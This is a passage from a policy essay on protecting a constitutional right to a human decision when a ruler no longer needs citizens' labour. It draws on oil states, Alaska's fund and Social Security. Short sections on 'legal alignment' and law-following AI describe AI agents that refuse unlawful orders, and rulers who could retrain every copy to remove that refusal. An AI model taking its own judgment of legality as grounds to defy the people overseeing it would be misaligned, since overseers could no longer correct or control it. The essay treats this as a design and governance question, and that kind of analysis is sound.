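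Weingast's *The Political Impediments to Economic Reform* sorts citizens of developing countries by how much a regime needs them. The regime looks after the groups it cannot survive without and bargains with others whose support it needs to reach a safe total. It can ignore supporters it could do without, and it usually taxes its opponents. Weingast argued that in a typical state without liberal protections, only the groups a regime needs to survive have the power to protect their interests. Magna Carta followed this pattern in 1215, when the barons who forced it on King John secured a promise of lawful judgment for free men at a time when many English people were unfree peasants.

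Elites might still defend part of the sample clause. A rich man who fears that a rival will gain control of the police has a strong reason to want a person to approve every detention. He could try to reserve this protection for people like himself, but a rival could then strip him of it by reclassifying him, so a rule that covers everybody is safer for him. He has no such reason to care whether a person decides on subsistence benefits.

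#### Officials and soldiers still have to obey

A ruler's orders achieve nothing until someone carries them out. South Korean commanders later testified that, on the night of martial law, they were ordered to drag members out of parliament. They did not carry out the orders. Studies of protest movements have found that campaigns are much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces change sides.

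Dragu and Polborn explain in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* how a written right can encourage such refusals. An official who refuses alone may lose her job, but one who refuses with many colleagues is much safer, so each has to guess what the others will do. If everyone knows what the law forbids, and knows that the others know it, officials can expect colleagues to join them in refusing an order that plainly breaks it. Campaigners could therefore strengthen the right by making sure all officials and guards know the text.

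Suppose a department has 100 officials and can punish up to 20 of them and still function. Each is willing to refuse an unlawful order if she expects at least 20 others to do the same. If they all expect only ten refusals, nobody refuses, and if they all expect thirty, everybody does. A well-known clause can raise their expectations from ten to thirty, so that everybody refuses, without changing anyone's opinion of the order.

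The effect depends on having many officials who would otherwise obey. If a government needs only a handful of them, as El Salvador's would have, it can pick people who will never refuse. Software may also take over the rest of the chain. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to write, interpret, administer and enforce law, and notes that they can already draft legislation and produce opinions like a judge's. If machines also guarded the prison, there would be no human guards to worry that an order was void.

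Kolt also describes a possible substitute, which he and others call legal alignment. Engineers would design AI systems to follow legal rules and respect legal values, so a system might refuse an unlawful order much as a conscientious official would, and could do so more consistently than people do. But, as with software judges, a government that controlled the training could remove this trait from every copy at once. Legal alignment would be a stronger safeguard if the ruler could not retrain the system alone.

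#### Foreign states may react

Sanctions from outside could raise K, but their record gives little reason to rely on them. Helfer found that states seldom punish others even for leaving treaties. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, many rich countries imposed some of the widest sanctions in modern history. That April, the International Monetary Fund forecast that the Russian economy would shrink by 8.5% that year, but it shrank by less than 3%, partly because Russia kept selling oil and gas. A government that let software decide who loses a benefit would not face sanctions on that scale.

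Foreign governments would have more influence over a country that depended on them for chips, electricity or access to AI models. They could cut off an elite that no longer needed workers more easily than they could cut off a country of farmers and factories. But they would have to care enough to do so, and their own rulers might face the same temptation.

#### Rulers may value legitimacy

People obey rules out of moral obligation as well as calculation. In a reply to Levinson, the legal scholar Chafetz argued that Levinson had overlooked political morality, and that at least some constitutional commitment comes from a sense of moral obligation to be ruled by what the community has determined. Álvaro Uribe's acceptance of the Colombian ruling against a third term may be an example. But defying the court would have been risky, so calculation could also explain his choice, and an outsider cannot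 tell the two motives apart.

A sense of obligation can make up the whole of K for a ruler who feels it strongly, whatever machines can do. But every later ruler has to feel it too. If each new ruler has a 90% chance of valuing the constitution enough to obey it, the chance that ten in a row will do so is only about 35% (0.9^10). A single ruler who does not could dismiss the human officials, and his successors might find it convenient not to bring them back.

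Legitimacy also depends on what the public believes. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI may give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour just as they need citizens less. A ruler who wanted to be admired could then try to change what people admire, for example by persuading them that a machine's decision is fairer than a person's. He might be right about many ordinary decisions, so the public would struggle to tell which ones he wanted to automate for his own reasons.

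## What happened to constitutional rights in states that live on oil revenue

No country has a post-labour elite yet, so any theory about one has to rely on the closest cases on record. These are rentier states, which get most of their revenue from sources such as oil and collect little tax on their citizens' work. *Will Kuwait's Parliamentary Democracy Be Restored, Reformed, or Repudiated?* (Al Jasser and Brown, 2025) reports that oil provides over 80% of the Kuwaiti government's revenue. About 80% of employed Kuwaitis work for the state, and foreigners do much of the remaining work. If Kuwaiti citizens stopped working, the government would have trouble issuing permits, but oil production would probably continue.

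### How oil money could weaken rights

The Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy described rentier states in 1970, and Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the theory in *The Rentier State* (1987). In their account, a ruler who needs taxes has to get people to pay them, and those people can ask for something in return. The English Parliament, for example, gained much of its power by granting or refusing money to kings. A ruler whose income comes from foreign oil buyers does not need to make that bargain.

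Oil money also pays for public jobs, subsidies and gifts that give people a reason not to complain. In January 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, Kuwait's emir gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, then about $3,500, and free basic food for over a year. Protests continued, and that November protesters forced their way into the parliament building. The prime minister resigned soon afterwards.

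The remaining mechanism is repression. Oil pays for police and soldiers, and a rich government can recruit them from abroad, as Bahrain does for much of its police force. Governments that rely on oil also tend to torture, kill and imprison more people, perhaps because a ruler who does not depend on citizens' taxes loses less by abusing them.

### The dispute over the data

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) tested the theory on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. It compared each state's oil exports, as a share of its economy, with its score on a democracy index five years later, controlling for differences such as income. Oil exporters scored lower, and not only in the Middle East. A state as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria was in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale. Other mineral exports had a similar effect, but other commodities did not. Ross found at least tentative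 support for the explanations based on taxes, spending and repression, and some for the idea that oil raises incomes without the education and specialised jobs that help people to organise.

Comparing countries in this way can mislead, because Saudi Arabia differs from Sweden in much more than oil and might have been an absolute monarchy without any. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2008) therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data that go back as far as 1800. They found no pattern of countries becoming less democratic as they came to depend more on oil. In the version published in 2011, some of their tests suggested that resources helped democracy.

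Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data using the same models. They accepted that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but found a pronounced resource curse from about 1980 onwards. They argue that foreign companies had taken much of the profit from oil in developing countries, so it did little for rulers until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s. Kuwait completed its takeover in 1975 and Venezuela in 1976, soon after the price of oil had quadrupled.

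That is a plausible reason to split the data, but it leaves a fairly short period and few oil states. Dictatorships also fell across Latin America and eastern Europe during that period, so the effect after 1980 consists largely of dictatorships surviving in oil states.

O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent continued the dispute in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, which used several measures of democracy and found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on any of them. Part of the disagreement comes from researchers asking different questions. Saudi Arabia has scored at or near the bottom of democracy indices for as long as they have existed, so a method that looks for changes in the score after changes in oil income can't detect an effect there, even if oil has kept its dynasty in power. Andersen and Ross asked about transitions to democracy, where a dictatorship that never changes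 counts as evidence.

Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reviewed the field and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable. The evidence that oil destroys democracies is much weaker. This suggests that independent revenue is more dangerous to an entrenched right once a ruler has escaped the limits on his power, because it helps him stay free of them.

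### What Kuwait's constitution promised

Kuwait is the most useful case because it combined oil wealth with strong written limits on its ruler. Under Article 174 of its 1962 constitution, in the Constitute Project's *Kuwait 1962 (reinst. 1992)*, an amendment needs the emir's agreement and the votes of two thirds of the National Assembly, the elected parliament. Nobody has ever amended the text.

Article 175 of Kuwait's constitution bars amendments to the emir's rule and to the principles of liberty and equality, except to strengthen those principles. Article 107 lets the emir dissolve the Assembly but requires an election within two months. If he does not hold one, the old Assembly regains its powers and must meet at once. Article 181 allows parts of the constitution to be suspended only under martial law, and even then the Assembly must keep meeting.

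On paper, these rules are stricter than the German or Greek ones in several respects. Emirs have set them aside three times.

| Suspension | What came before | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 to 1981 | Turmoil in the region and clashes between parliament and government | The emir called elections under the old constitution |
| 1986 to 1992 | Members were about to investigate a stock market crash amid allegations of corruption in the ruling family | Protests, the Iraqi occupation, a promise made in exile and American pressure |
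| May 2024 to the present | Ten cabinet resignations and four elections since 2020 | The emir set a limit of four years, which runs out in May 2028 |

On 10 May 2024 Kuwait's emir, Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah, dissolved an Assembly that voters had elected five weeks earlier and that had not yet met. He suspended seven articles of the constitution, including 107 and 181, according to Arab Center Washington DC's *The Supremacy of Executive Power in Kuwait*. Brown's *Kuwait in Suspended Animation* (2024) points out that one of the suspended articles forbade him to do this. The order's wording was almost identical to that of the 1976 order. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Kuwait* (2025), the emir suspended more articles than his predecessors had, apparently so that the government could make laws, and even amend the constitution, without a later Assembly reviewing them.

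Like the sample clause, Article 181 requires parliament to keep sitting during an emergency. It failed in Kuwait because nobody with the power to stop the emir tried. He left Article 175 alone, so the constitution's text still protects the principles of liberty and equality as strongly as before.

### Why parliament came back twice

Al Jasser and Brown say that neither of the earlier suspensions met immediate resistance. Both emirs promised to amend the constitution before restoring it, but neither managed to amend it.

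The restoration of Kuwait's parliament in 1981 is harder to explain. Brown credits domestic pressure, and the Arab Center describes former members of parliament and civil society groups mobilising. Al Jasser and Brown think that restoring parliament helped a new emir, Jaber al-Ahmad, secure his choice of crown prince. They link the suspension to the same succession dispute, but they date it to 1978, two years later than other accounts, which makes the link less certain. The 1979 revolution in Iran and Iraq's invasion of Iran the next year also gave the emir reasons to seek his citizens' support. Before the vote, he redrew the electoral districts in ways that helped loyal tribal candidates.

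The return of Kuwait's parliament in 1992 is better documented. From 1989, dismissed members of parliament led a protest movement, and many Kuwaitis rejected the emir's plan for a substitute assembly. The standoff was unresolved when Iraq invaded in August 1990. That October, in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, the exiled ruling family agreed with leading Kuwaitis, including opposition members, to restore the constitution after liberation. The United States, which led the war to drive Iraq out, then pressed the emir to honor the agreement, and Kuwait held elections in October 1992.

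The ruling family had enough money in exile because Kuwait had built up large investments abroad. But it needed Kuwaitis to keep recognising it as their government, and it needed a foreign army to retake the country. Citizens gained no leverage by refusing to work, so in the cost model these pressures belong with the ruler's other costs.

The threat from Iraq may also explain why Kuwait had a strong parliament to begin with. The political scientist Michael Herb argued in *The Wages of Oil* (2014) that Iraq's claim to the country in 1961 gave the emir a reason to share power with his citizens that other Gulf rulers lacked. Kuwaitis also had earlier experience with councils. They elected one in 1921, and in 1938, the year prospectors found oil, a more ambitious council tried to take over decision-making before the ruler shut it down.

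### Kuwait since May 2024

The emir had promised to appoint a committee within six months to propose constitutional amendments, but he had not done so by November 2025, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Debt, Decree, and Development* (2025). It also notes that the US government had issued no official comment for or against the suspension. In 1991 Washington had pressed for parliament's return.

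Many Kuwaitis did not object at first, because they blamed parliament for years of deadlock. Al Jasser and Brown wrote in March 2025 that opinion was turning, and they thought parliament was more likely to return than to be abolished. The government has since made open opposition more dangerous. On 5 September 2026 Kuwait's highest ordinary court gave prison terms to several former members of parliament, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026). One received two years for challenging the emir's prerogatives, and another received one year with hard labour for insulting the judges of the Constitutional Court.

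Some of the convictions arose from social media posts about a biometric system. In May 2023 the interior ministry began requiring citizens and residents to have their fingerprints and faces scanned. Politicians and activists criticised the procedure, and prosecutors charged them with spreading false news. Anyone campaigning against automated decisions in such a country would run the same risk.

Kuwait's courts have not helped parliament. The Constitutional Court was willing to enforce the rules against members of parliament, and annulled elections on procedural grounds in 2012, 2013 and 2023. In June 2026 a committee of the court rejected a challenge to the law that suspends the Assembly's internal rules, according to the Kuwaiti newspaper Al-Jarida. The emir appoints all the judges.

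#### Taking away the person who holds the right

Kuwait's government has also reduced the number of people who can claim a citizen's rights. By mid-2025 it had revoked the citizenship of more than 50,000 people, about 3% of all citizens, according to ECDHR's *Citizenship Revocation in Kuwait*. The government said it was correcting fraud, but many of those affected were women who had lawfully become citizens through marriage. A court had classed nationality decisions as sovereign acts, which judges may not review.

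In July 2026 the academic Mohammed al-Matar, an online critic of Kuwait's government, wrote that it had revoked his citizenship, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Authorities continue to use nationality as a political weapon against dissidents*. Two decrees this year changed the nationality law. The first reinforced the government's claim that citizenship is a sovereign matter, according to ADHRB's *Kuwait’s citizenship law overhaul amid mass revocations and growing human rights concerns* (2026). The second, in August, took away naturalised Kuwaitis' right to vote or stand for parliament, according to Arab Times' *Naturalized Kuwaitis lose vote or poll run* (2026). If the Assembly returns in 2028, a smaller electorate will choose it.

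The sample clause on the right to a human decision protects any "person", so a government could not remove detainees from its scope by revoking their citizenship. Benefits are less secure, because a law may reserve them for citizens. Paragraph 13 covers any act that has the effect of ending a benefit, whatever the authority calls it, so an official would have to approve each revocation that cut off someone's subsistence. Kuwait's government, however, would presumably have found officials willing to approve them.

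Parliament's supporters can still point to the earlier suspensions, which lasted five and six years. Pressure took several years to build each time, so two and a half years of relative quiet prove little. The constitution is still officially honoured. On 12 November 2026, the day after its 64th anniversary, Al-Anba's *الذكرى الـ 64 لإقرار الدستور الحصن المنيع في مواجهة التحديات الداخلية والخارجية* (2026) called it an impregnable fortress.

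### Norway and Botswana, where institutions came first

Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, names Botswana and Norway as resource-rich countries that did well while others did badly. Both countries had parliaments and courts before the resource revenue arrived.

Norway was already a democracy when an oil company found its first big field in 1969. Its constitution dates from 1814, its governments have answered to parliament since 1884, and women gained the vote on equal terms in 1913. A ruler who wanted the oil revenue for himself would have had to overthrow that democracy to get it. Parliament taxes oil profits at 78% and has saved the proceeds in a fund now worth around two trillion dollars. Since 2001 governments have aimed to spend no more than the fund's expected real return, now put at 3% a year. That limit is only a political agreement, which a simple majority could drop,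 but most parties support it, which makes it a good example of functional entrenchment.

Botswana became independent in 1966, and prospectors found its first major diamond deposit the following year. In *An African Success Story* (2003), Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson traced Botswana's good record partly to older customs that obliged chiefs to discuss decisions in public assemblies. A 1967 law gave mineral rights to the nation instead of the tribes whose land held the minerals. The same party governed for 58 years but held regular elections. In October 2024, during a slump in diamond sales, it won only four of 61 seats, and the president conceded at once.

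Rights in Botswana have been less secure for people with little political influence. The government moved San communities out of the Central Kalahari Game Reserve between 1997 and 2002. In 2006 the High Court ruled two to one that the government had taken their land unlawfully. The government then let only the applicants named in the case return freely, and it refused to let them use a borehole until the Court of Appeal overruled it in 2011. The courts kept working and the state mostly obeyed their rulings, but as narrowly as it could.

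Two successes could be luck, but a comparison of many countries by Masi and colleagues (2024) offers wider support. It found that income from resources such as oil and minerals weakens a state's ability to raise taxes, but that the effect disappears where institutions constrain the executive. Venezuela is a reason not to rely on this too much. It was a democracy from 1958, well before it nationalised its oil in 1976, and its institutions still broke down after 1999. But oil had financed its dictators from the 1920s, so its democratic institutions came before oil only if one counts from nationalisation.

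This gives some support for entrenching a right early, while rulers still need the public, and less for entrenching it after they have found another source of income.

### Alaska's locked fund and unlocked dividend

Alaska allows a closer comparison because it made two promises about the same oil money and put only one of them in its constitution. In 1976, shortly before oil production began at Prudhoe Bay, voters amended the state constitution to create the Permanent Fund. The state must put at least a quarter of certain mineral revenues into the fund and may use the principal only for investments that produce income. Changing these rules would take two thirds of each chamber of the legislature and a majority of voters. Nobody has changed them in fifty years, and by 2025 the fund was worth around $80 billion.

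The other promise is the yearly dividend that the state has paid to almost every resident since 1982. A statute sets a formula for the amount, but the constitution does not mention the dividend. For over thirty years this omission made no difference. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters rejected using some of the fund's earnings to pay for government, and politicians left the dividend alone.

Oil prices then collapsed in 2014 and the state ran short of money. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money set aside for dividends, and each resident received $1,022. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment had allowed the legislature to commit the fund's income by law, as the dividend statute did. In August 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in *Wielechowski v. State*. It held that the legislature must appropriate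 money for the dividend each year, as it does for other spending, and that the governor may veto it.

Since then the amount has depended on the year's politics. In 2022, an election year when oil was expensive, residents received $3,284, including a one-off payment for energy costs. In 2025 they received $1,000, though the formula would have given them well over $3,000.

The dividend's popularity protected it for 34 years and probably still keeps politicians from abolishing it, but it did not protect the amount paid once the state had a deficit. The principal did not depend on popularity in the bad years, because the governor had no lawful way to spend it. However, it is not fully protected from inflation, because the legislature has to vote to top it up. The legislature skipped this in some of the lean years after 2015, though it later made large extra deposits.

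A right to a human decision resembles Alaska's dividend more than the fund's principal, because it costs money every year. A constitution can forbid the state to cut off a benefit without an official's signature, but the legislature still has to pay the official. The sample clause therefore requires the government to continue benefits when there are too few officials. Alaska's judges enforced the constitution faithfully, so a drafter could have saved the dividend only by writing it into the amendment.

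### Where the comparison with AI fails

States that live on oil revenue still need workers. Kuwait's economy depends on foreigners, who make up most of the population and have no political representation. The government can deport them, and deported more than 35,000 in 2024. Since July 2025 foreign workers have needed their employer's permission to travel abroad, according to Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026). Kuwait's rulers therefore get labour from people with very little bargaining power, and their own citizens lose the leverage that comes from being needed. Machines could have much the same effect on citizens elsewhere, and a government could not be embarrassed by how it treated the machines or lose them to a better-paying neighbour.

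Even a small workforce can matter a great deal if it controls the source of the state's income. In the autumn of 1978 Iran's oil workers went on strike, and production fell from almost six million barrels a day to less than two million. The shah could pay soldiers to break up demonstrations but could not get the oil out without the strikers. In February 1979 the army's commanders declared it neutral, and the monarchy collapsed. Iran is one of the clearest cases of citizens defeating a rentier ruler, but the outcome depended on oil workers and soldiers, whom a post-labour elite might not need.

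Outside protectors also limit what these rulers can do. About 13,500 American troops were based in Kuwait in January 2025. In November 2026 Al-Anba estimated that the year's war and Iranian attacks had done $200 billion in damage to the Gulf states, so they still need protection. A protector can insist on a parliament, as the United States did in 1991, or say nothing, as it did in 2024. A country that built its own automated weapons would have less reason to heed its protector.

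Income from natural resources is unstable. When prices fall, the state has to cut spending or raise taxes, and either gives citizens something to bargain over. Alaska's dividend and Botswana's change of government followed such slumps. Nobody knows whether income from AI would be as volatile.

The largest gap in the evidence is that few oil states were full democracies when the money arrived. Ross and others mostly measured how long dictatorships last, while a drafter in a working democracy wants to know whether it would survive if its rulers no longer needed its citizens. Norway has remained democratic, but its citizens still work and fund most of the state budget, with oil money covering only about a quarter. Its governments have always needed their citizens, so Norway has not faced that test either.

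## Giving the right defenders with power of their own

Iran's oil workers could cut off the shah's income, and Kuwait's exiled rulers needed their citizens to recognise them. Both groups had power over their government that no constitution had given them. A drafter can't create that kind of power by decree, but the wording of a right affects who has a reason to defend it and whether those people already know one another when it is breached.

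### Which constitutional rights governments respect

In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016), Chilton and Versteeg tested whether governments behave better after their constitutions gain any of six political rights. A country that guarantees the right to form unions might have tolerated unions anyway, so they compared countries that were about equally likely to have a given right. They calculated that likelihood from each country's general preference for rights in each year, which they estimated using the rights that constitutions adopted from 1946 onwards. Only "organizational" rights, above all the rights to unionise and to form political parties, were associated with better treatment in practice.

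Chilton and Versteeg's 2020 book, *How Constitutional Rights Matter*, adds freedom of religion to the rights that seem to work. Their summary, *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell*, reports no improvement for free speech, freedom of movement, education, healthcare or the ban on torture.

Their explanation starts from Weingast's game, in which people resist a breach only if they agree it is one and expect others to join them. An organisation can tell its members that the government has crossed a line and assure them that they won't be protesting alone. Unions, parties and churches exist for purposes other than defending rights, but a government that violates their rights threatens the organisations themselves, so they have a motive and the means to resist. Nobody needs an organisation to speak freely, so free speech depends on groups founded specifically to defend it, and many governments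 now restrict such groups.

This can work under autocrats too, because many want to appear to follow the constitution that keeps them in power. But Chilton and Versteeg compare constitutional rights to speed bumps, which slow a government but will not stop one set on repression.

Their method compares countries that value rights in general to a similar degree. But a country with an unusually strong labour movement may have adopted the union clause and respected it because of that movement, so a drafter cannot be sure that the clause itself did much. Measures of torture are also unreliable, since countries with more monitors tend to report more of it. Even so, the evidence suggests that a right does better when an organisation already depends on it.

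### Turning an individual right into a shared one

Most laws treat the right to a human decision as an individual right. A woman whose benefit has stopped, for example, decides by herself whether to complain. Constitutions have protected this type of right badly. But the right to a human decision has one advantage over free speech: it creates jobs, and the people who hold them can organise, as can claimants, given some help.

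The obvious way to help people defend the right is to let associations sue. Suppose an agency wrongly takes $50 a month from each of 40,000 people. After a year, it makes no sense for one of them to spend $2,000 on a lawsuit over $600, but together they have lost $24 million, and one association could sue for all of them. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined data from several agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit fraud. Civil rights groups brought the case, and the country's largest trade union joined them. The people SyRI flagged usually didn't know about it, so they could hardly have sued.

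The GDPR lets a person authorise a non-profit body to act for them, and leaves each member state to decide whether such a body may sue without anyone's authorisation. Germany allows it, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice let a German consumer federation sue Facebook's parent company without identifying any harmed user. Paragraph 4 of the sample clause also allows such suits, because it lets any association that protects people in the claimant's position sue.

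Associations can represent people badly. *The Constitutional Standing of Corporations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2013) supports letting organisations litigate constitutional rights, but asks courts to scrutinise cases where an organisation's interests conflict with those of its members. A union of benefit officials might sue to protect jobs while claimants wait longer for their money. A government could also set up a friendly association to bring a weak case and lose it. A drafter can limit the damage by providing that a judgment against an association does not bind anyone who took no part in the case.

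#### A duty to refuse

Paragraph 2 protects an official who departs from a machine's advice, but not one who defies her minister. Some professions already have ethical rules that make refusal a duty, and these have occasionally stopped a state from acting. In February 2006 a federal judge allowed California to execute Michael Morales with its usual drugs only if an expert made sure that he was unconscious. Two anaesthetists agreed to attend, but withdrew on ethical grounds hours before the execution, when they learned that they might have to intervene. California postponed the execution and has not carried out any since, partly because of later lawsuits and a governor's moratorium. Other states have found doctors who will take part, often under laws that keep their names secret.

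A profession can also fail as a whole. In 2015 an independent review found that officials of the American Psychological Association had colluded with the Defense Department to keep the association's ethical rules on interrogating prisoners loose. The members then voted for a ban, after most of the harm was done. It is therefore risky to let a professional body decide what its members must refuse, and safer to put the duty in the constitution:

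> 15. People who receive benefits, people in detention and officials who decide under this article may each form associations. No authority may dissolve such an association, restrict its income or treat it worse than similar associations, unless a court finds that it has committed a serious crime. An association may sue under this article without paying court fees, and a judgment against it binds no one else. An official must refuse to sign a decision that she believes is unlawful, and must give written reasons. No one may penalise a refusal made in good faith. After a refusal, the authority may ask one other official, chosen by lot, to sign. If that official also refuses, the decision may not go ahead without new facts. The authority must show every refusal to the person affected and to any court that hears the case.

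Without the rule about the lot, a minister could keep asking until someone signed. Suppose 60% of officials would refuse to detain a strike organiser. If the authority picks two at random, both refuse in 36% of cases (0.6²), and the organiser stays free. A few obstinate officials could block detentions much less often. If only 5% would refuse to detain a violent suspect, both refuse in one case in 400.

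A government could still dismiss its officials in a general reorganisation and hire more obedient ones, and the lot would then offer no protection. This is a reason to include people from outside the civil service in the associations.

### How a policy can recruit its own supporters

Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, describe three ways a party can make its policies hard to undo without changing the rules for repeal. It can strengthen its allies or weaken its opponents, change who belongs to the political community, or move decisions to a body sympathetic to its side. In their example, a coalition that fails to pass a constitutional amendment protecting its climate rules could still protect them by setting up a market in emission permits, because the companies that held the permits would lobby to keep them valuable.

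The sociologist Paul Starr told DiMaggio, in *Democracy's Long Game*, that some policies last because of the support they generate once they begin. His example is Social Security, the American public pension, which also shows how much of that support a government can plan.

#### Social Security

Congress created Social Security in 1935 and paid for it with a tax on wages. In 1941 Luther Gulick, an expert on public administration, suggested to President Franklin Roosevelt that the tax had been a mistake. According to the Social Security Administration's *Luther Gulick Memorandum*, Roosevelt conceded the economic argument but said the contributions gave workers a "legal, moral, and political right" to their pensions, so that "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program".

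He was wrong about the legal right. Ephram Nestor, an immigrant from Bulgaria, had paid the tax for 19 years when the United States deported him in 1956 because he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. The government stopped his pension under a law that Congress had passed after he left the party. In 1960 the Supreme Court ruled against him by five votes to four, holding that workers have no accrued property right in their benefits.

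The political right to benefits was much stronger, but it took decades to develop. In the 1950s, when pensions were small and many older people had none, older people took less part in politics than younger adults. Campbell, in *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens*, argues that the programme changed this by giving them a steady income and free time, visibly tying their welfare to the government, and creating a shared identity that parties and lobby groups could appeal to. By the early 1980s they voted, donated and contacted officials more than younger people did. In 1981 the Reagan administration proposed to cut benefits for early retirees and delay increases for inflation, but dropped the plan after a flood of letters to Congress. Two decades later pensioners fought George W. Bush's plan for partial privatisation, which also failed.

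Poorer pensioners, who depended on Social Security for more of their income, were more likely than rich ones to write to officials about it, the reverse of the usual pattern in American politics. The programme remains popular. The Roosevelt Institute (2026), a progressive think tank, reports that 96% of Americans consider it valuable, and that 77% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats oppose benefit cuts.

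Levinson and Sachs acknowledge a difficulty with those figures. A policy that nearly everyone wants may survive simply because it is popular, as laws against murder do. They call a policy entrenched only if it survives when a majority would change it. Whichever is true of Social Security, its defenders did not stop Congress from raising the full retirement age from 65 to 67 in 1983. The increase was phased in so slowly that it applies in full only to people born in 1960 or later, and few of those who would lose were old enough to be organised.

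#### Welfare recipients and their caseworkers

American welfare for poor families had the opposite effect on its recipients. *The Reciprocal Participation-Policy Relationship*, the opening chapter of Campbell's 2003 book, reports that they took part in politics even less than their income and education would predict. To get the money they had to answer intrusive questions from caseworkers who seemed free to decide as they liked, and many concluded that they could not influence the government. In the 1990s Congress ended their legal entitlement to benefits.

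This is awkward for anyone defending a right to a human decision, because the humiliating part of welfare was dealing with a person. Huq made a similar point about hurried officials. The humiliation is a reason to require a human only for decisions against someone, so that claimants who qualify never have to deal with an official. It also suggests that people on means-tested benefits will be weak defenders of the right if they have to defend it alone.

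The drafter can recruit stronger defenders by stating that paragraph 1(c) covers old-age pensions. Agencies rarely stop a pension, so the extra reviews would cost little, and the clause would gain the support of the most politically active age group. But pensioners may not care much about a procedure they hardly ever need. Their letters to Congress defended their income, so campaigners would have to publicise cases in which software mistakenly stopped someone's pension.

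#### Weakening the defenders

A government can also use the same methods in reverse, to weaken a group. In 2011 Wisconsin's Republican legislature limited most public employees' unions to bargaining over basic wages, stopped employers from collecting union dues, and required the unions to win a vote every year to keep representing workers. Union membership fell from about 14% of the state's workers in 2010 to about 8% in 2016. Levinson and Sachs point out that the legislature exempted every union that had endorsed the Republican governor, including some police and firefighters' unions.

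The tactic is much older. From the late 1930s, unions sent organisers into the American South and paid the poll taxes that kept poor people from voting. In Huntsville, Alabama, they paid the tax for 4,000 workers, and a conservative congressman lost his seat. Southern legislatures then turned to laws against unions.

A government that wanted to make the sample clause ineffective could similarly favour the officers who carry out detentions and break the union of the officials who review those detentions. Paragraph 15 forbids treating one association worse than similar ones, but a court would have to decide which associations are similar, and Wisconsin's law survived most of its early challenges.

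### Power that does not come from work

Officials can refuse to cooperate only while the state employs them, and a union of claimants has nothing to withhold. If AI reduces what a ruler loses when people stop working, as in the cost model, the threat of other losses has to deter him from repealing the right. Five sources of such losses can be compared by who could remove them and how fast.

| Source of resistance | Who could remove it | How quickly |
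|---|---|---|
| Citizens' shares in productive assets | The owners, by selling; parliament, by taxing or seizing them | Months or years |
| Regions with their own courts and police | The central government, where it has takeover powers | About a day, in Catalonia in 2017 |
| Rival elites | The ruler, by arresting them or buying them off | One night, in Saudi Arabia in 2017 |
| Foreign partners | Their own governments | As soon as they want something else more |
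| AI systems that refuse unlawful orders | Whoever trains them or chooses the supplier | As long as it takes to install another version |

If most income comes from machines, people who own a share of those machines don't need wages or a benefit that software can stop. But people can sell their shares. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens about 148 million vouchers to exchange for stakes in state companies. Many sold them cheaply or lost them in dubious funds, and within a few years a small group controlled the most valuable firms. Alaska's constitution avoids this by preventing both politicians and residents from taking the principal of the state's Permanent Fund.

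Ownership is also a legal claim, and a ruler who ignores courts can ignore shareholders. Its main value is probably that it gives people income and free time, which Campbell found helped Social Security recipients organise, and that they can use these before the courts are gone. This works slowly, but a ruler who wanted to take ownership away would have to offend millions of owners at once.

A regional government with its own judges and police can refuse to carry out an unlawful order, and unlike a protest movement it already has a budget and a chain of command. In the United States, the federal government may not order state officers to enforce federal law. In some other countries, the central government can quickly remove a region's protection. On 27 October 2017, after Catalonia's parliament declared independence, the Spanish senate authorised the central government to take over the region,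 and within a day the government had dismissed Catalonia's leaders and its police chief. India's central government has suspended state governments more than a hundred times since 1950.

Spain was enforcing its constitution against a region that had broken it, so the power has proper uses. Regions can also oppress people, as southern US states did when they kept Black citizens from voting. The clause should therefore bind regional authorities as well, and any central takeover of a regional court should have to follow the procedure in paragraph 6.

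**Rival elites.** In November 2017 Saudi Arabia detained hundreds of princes, ministers and businessmen, many in a luxury hotel in Riyadh. The government called it a campaign against corruption. Most were released without a public trial after handing over money or property, which the attorney general valued at over $100 billion in total.

Arrests like these could prompt rich people elsewhere to defend the rule on detention, but they would have to act early. A faction can buy off its rivals one at a time before it controls the police, and can jail them overnight once it does.

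A government cannot arrest its foreign partners, but other priorities can distract them. In December 2022 the EU froze billions of euros for Hungary over corruption and the independence of its courts. On 13 December 2023 the European Commission released about €10 billion. The next day EU leaders agreed to open membership talks with Ukraine, a decision that Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, could have vetoed. The Commission said that Hungary had carried out the required court reforms, but many members of the European Parliament thought the Commission had released the money to buy Orbán's consent. Such pressure is more reliable when a treaty or a court sets the conditions for lifting it, because ministers then have less room to trade it for something else.

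#### AI systems that refuse

Law-following AI is a form of legal alignment, the idea of building AI systems to respect the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI agents, meaning systems that can do computer-based work as well as human experts. An earlier essay, *Law-Following AI 1*, defines a law-following system as one that rigorously follows a set of human rules as if it were a person bound by them, whether or not the human it works for wants it to. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that a state should verify that agents follow the law before giving them any government power.

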